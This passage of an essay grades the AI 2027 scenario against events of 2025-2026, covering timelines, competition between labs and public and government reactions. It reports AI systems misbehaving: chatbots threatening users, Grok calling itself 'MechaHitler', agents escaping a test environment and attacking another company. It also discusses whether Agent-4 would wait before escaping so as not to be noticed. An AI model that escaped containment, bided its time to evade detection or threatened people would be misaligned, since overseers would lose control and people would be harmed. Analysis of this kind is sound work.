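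The grading gives almost no evidence of whether people reacted as predicted, because the story contains hardly any reactions to danger in 2025. The closest item is a prediction that there would be no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened users. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the graders count this as a possible counterexample, since it isn't clear how far users had provoked it.

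Slower progress does affect reactions indirectly, by giving people more time. The scenario puts the last chance of control in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the speed, the same developments would take 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, which moves that chance to about May 2029. The 17 extra months are more than twice the 196-day lag from 2026. The graders expected a further delay because growth in computing power and staff would slow, and they put the move from full automation of coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These estimates all rest on a single year's data.

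They also found that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, rather than three to nine months as in the story. A company nine months ahead has a lot to lose from a rule that slows everybody, and OpenBrain resists one. When companies are nearly level, any one that slows down alone risks falling behind, but each gives up little by accepting a rule that also binds the others. That may be part of the reason real companies asked for help in 2026.

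The next table compares the reactions written for 2026 with the record.

| In the story | In reality | The story has |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to merge its AI developers in mid-2026 | No public sign of a merger; China agreed with the United States on a channel for AI incidents | Probably too much |
| Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington | Small protests, widespread worry in polls and local opposition to datacentres | Too much protest, too little local opposition |
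| The American government quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain | A voluntary testing scheme, a voluntary accord, a subpoena and a federal investigation | Too little |
| The leading company doesn't slow down for safety | OpenAI paused some of its training twice and shelved a model | Too little |
| Staff stay quiet until the whistleblower of October 2027 | More than a thousand employees signed a public letter | Too little |
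| European governments do nothing | The EU gained powers to fine developers, but postponed other rules | Too little |

The story shows too little reaction in 2026 mainly because it has too few accidents. Its AIs do nothing dramatic before September 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that even Agent-4 would try to escape, because someone would eventually notice and the AI would gain more by waiting. In the real 2026, much weaker agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company instead of waiting, and people noticed. A writer can describe every actor sensibly and still get the reactions wrong by leaving out the events that would have provoked them.

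AI 2027 also underestimated how much the public would know. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself from January 2027 and releases only a weaker version in July. A reader of the grading pointed out that customers seemed to be getting the best coding agents within about a month of the companies' own staff. That may be changing, as OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to selected testers and shelved its successor. If companies withhold their best models for safety reasons, the public will see less of what those models can do, and the secrecy in the story's 2027 section will be more plausible.
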